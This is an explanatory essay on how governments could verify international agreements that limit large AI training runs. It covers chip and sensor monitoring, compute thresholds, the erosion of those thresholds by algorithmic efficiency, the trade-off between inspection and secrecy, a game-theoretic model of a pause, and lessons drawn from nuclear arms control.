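*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared model came from the training its owner described, that it met the agreed rules, that all work at known data centres was accounted for, and that nobody was hiding other data centres. The report proposes six layers of checking.

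| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | Some chips have basic versions, but hard technical problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors measure how hard the chips work, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Needs research and new equipment |
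| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use |

Satellite photographs, which were central in 1972, are only a supplement here.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would catch it would be 66% with three independent layers and 88% with all six. But the three layers that governments could use soon all depend on people. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Threats would do less to weaken checks that use chips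 and sensors, but each country would worry that the other's suppliers had tampered with the hardware.

A year later the technology was still immature. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reported in August 2026 that most of the promising ideas had no working prototype and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. It wants the government and industry to build test sites and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching cheats. If governments want a deal before any of this is ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

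Some companies are voluntarily becoming a little more open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power. In it, the company also promises to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. This could provide useful practice, but checking a company that chooses its own inspectors is much easier than checking a rival state.

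### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty around such checks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, so their proposed limits are strict. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used.

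| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 18 days to reach 10²².

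Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, far more than the 18 visits a year that New START allowed. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, since a few people can test an idea on a small number of chips.

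The chips would survive. Chile and Argentina disarmed some ships in 1903 but kept the hulls. Similarly, a country that kept its chips could resume training quickly. The authors accept this risk, although they estimate a country starting without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild.

The draft is also dated. It was meant to take effect before AI could do much AI research itself. Once AI can do that, according to the draft, governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive checks. IFP reports that Anthropic's models already outperform human researchers on some research tasks.

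### How better algorithms wear away a limit

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because the computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen about threefold a year. Sixteen chips would now need five years to train a model at the 10²⁴ limit. If the trend continued, in three years they could train an equally capable one in about 67 days. Monitors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

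*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold could therefore miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed a California AI law, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a threshold ten times lower would offset only about two years of those gains.

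Training after the main stage makes limits harder to check. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of the main stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. A limit would have to count this later training too.

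Outsiders also struggle to tell how much computing a company has used. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and marked the estimate as speculative. A limit of 10²⁶ would fall within that range, so a rival government without access to Anthropic's records could not tell whether the company had complied.

Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing by getting more out of each permitted unit, much as MIRV put several warheads on each permitted missile. The cruisers that weakened the 1922 limit on battleships are a looser parallel.

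backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online forum post, called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on counting computing. A reply pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used much more, which is fair. A limit could still catch those. But to keep it at the same level of ability, governments would have to lower it every year or so, and to know by how much, they would need to know how good each other's algorithms were. Companies guard that information closely.

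### Proof and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections expose secrets. Daley argues that in AI this problem can be self-reinforcing. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping anything.

To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. A rival could even learn from records of breakdowns how reliable the equipment was. A government could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

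A country that fears spying will restrict access. The other country then has less evidence of compliance, and opponents of the agreement there can demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which makes the first country more worried about spying. Better analysis might not help, because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also work out more secrets from the same data.

Daley cites the nuclear test ban as an example of how opponents use uncertainty. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Seismology could narrow the disagreement, but it couldn't settle how much risk was acceptable.

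He proposes three remedies:

- **Separate the evidence from the secrets.** Monitoring should reveal whether a country complied and as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on.
- **Test doubts jointly.** Experts whom both sides trust should try to defeat the system under agreed rules, then publish how uncertain the results are without publishing their methods. Anyone who demanded more access would need evidence from such tests.
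- **Catch violations during training.** A warning is little use once the model is finished and copied. The agreement would need continuous records, a fast way to challenge a suspicious run, and penalties that rise from closer inspection to loss of market access.

Daley expects these steps only to slow the cycle. The START treaties show that separating evidence from secrets can work, since inspectors counted warheads that were kept under covers, though the covers sometimes got in the way. Joint testing also has a precedent in the work on checks for a complete nuclear test ban, but that work took scientists two decades.

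The cycle is not inevitable. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect undeclared Soviet sites. It accepted less proof of compliance because it wanted the INF Treaty and did not want the Soviets to make the same inspections in the United States. The cycle is more dangerous when governments only weakly want a limit, as seems true of both governments in the 2026 talks on AI.

### A pause with a clock

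Even good monitoring is useless if the warning comes too late to act on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time two countries would have to act. In the model, they agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The danger is that one country, which is six months behind, secretly resumes work.

If the country behind cheated from the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is twice its original lag, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less and less to pick up once the leader stops. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A country that waits before cheating therefore starts with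 the same AI but more chips. Catching up would take 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Monitors who need ten months to notice cheating would therefore catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

Gan then compares the cost of monitoring with what each country gains from the pause. In invented units, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. Let m be the average rate at which monitoring detects cheating, per month, and W the number of months in which a response is still useful. The chance of detecting a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mW). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

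2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mW)) + 3.2 × e^(−mW)

This requires mW to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. W must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from monitoring than it gained from the pause.

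| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

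Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which gives both countries less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8 because a country that cheated then could not catch up before the planned restart at month 36, not because cooperation fails.

The shrinking window follows from the growth in computing power, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan assumes the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing and the risks of disaster behind the payoffs. Those risks are 10% if both pause, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race. Gan takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If growing computing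 power shortened that response time too, the pause might hold only until month 12.4.

Computing power may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Doubling every six months, as Gan expects, would mean fourfold growth in a year, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity grew 2.6-fold. Slower growth would give an agreement more time. However, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, and that may be the better measure if agents do much of the research.

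In the AI Futures Project's scenario, fear of AI also makes a pause harder to enforce at first. A race is so likely to end in disaster that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only at month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

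Deterrence in this model also offers weak protection. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would have only a 32% chance of detecting it in time. A government that thought one successful breakout would be fatal would not accept those odds. Raising the chance to 90% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Gan's costs cover only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes.

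However, even if a follower in Gan's example cheated and passed the paused leader, the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The follower would benefit from cheating only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

An agreement could preserve the time needed to detect violations by limiting new chips as well as training. The ABM Treaty similarly limited large radars, which took much longer to build than interceptors. But those radars had no commercial customers, while a freeze on new chips would hold back every ordinary use of AI.

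### Whether nuclear history is a good guide

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and many researchers doubt that the comparison holds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

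Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers terms for describing rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so they were likely to report some.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the comparison for military AI because nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers checking each other's promises. They say its main weakness is that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished SS-20 missiles from SS-25s, but no existing instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. Methods for reading a model's internal workings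 do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The comparison is therefore much stronger for chips and data centres than for the models that run on them.

Nuclear history also suggests that a country may reject limits it considers unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI pause the same way while it is behind. Gan's example avoids this problem by giving each country half of the eventual control over AI. If the leader gets 55%, the country behind has less to gain from pausing, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader accepts 45%, the date moves to month 25.7.
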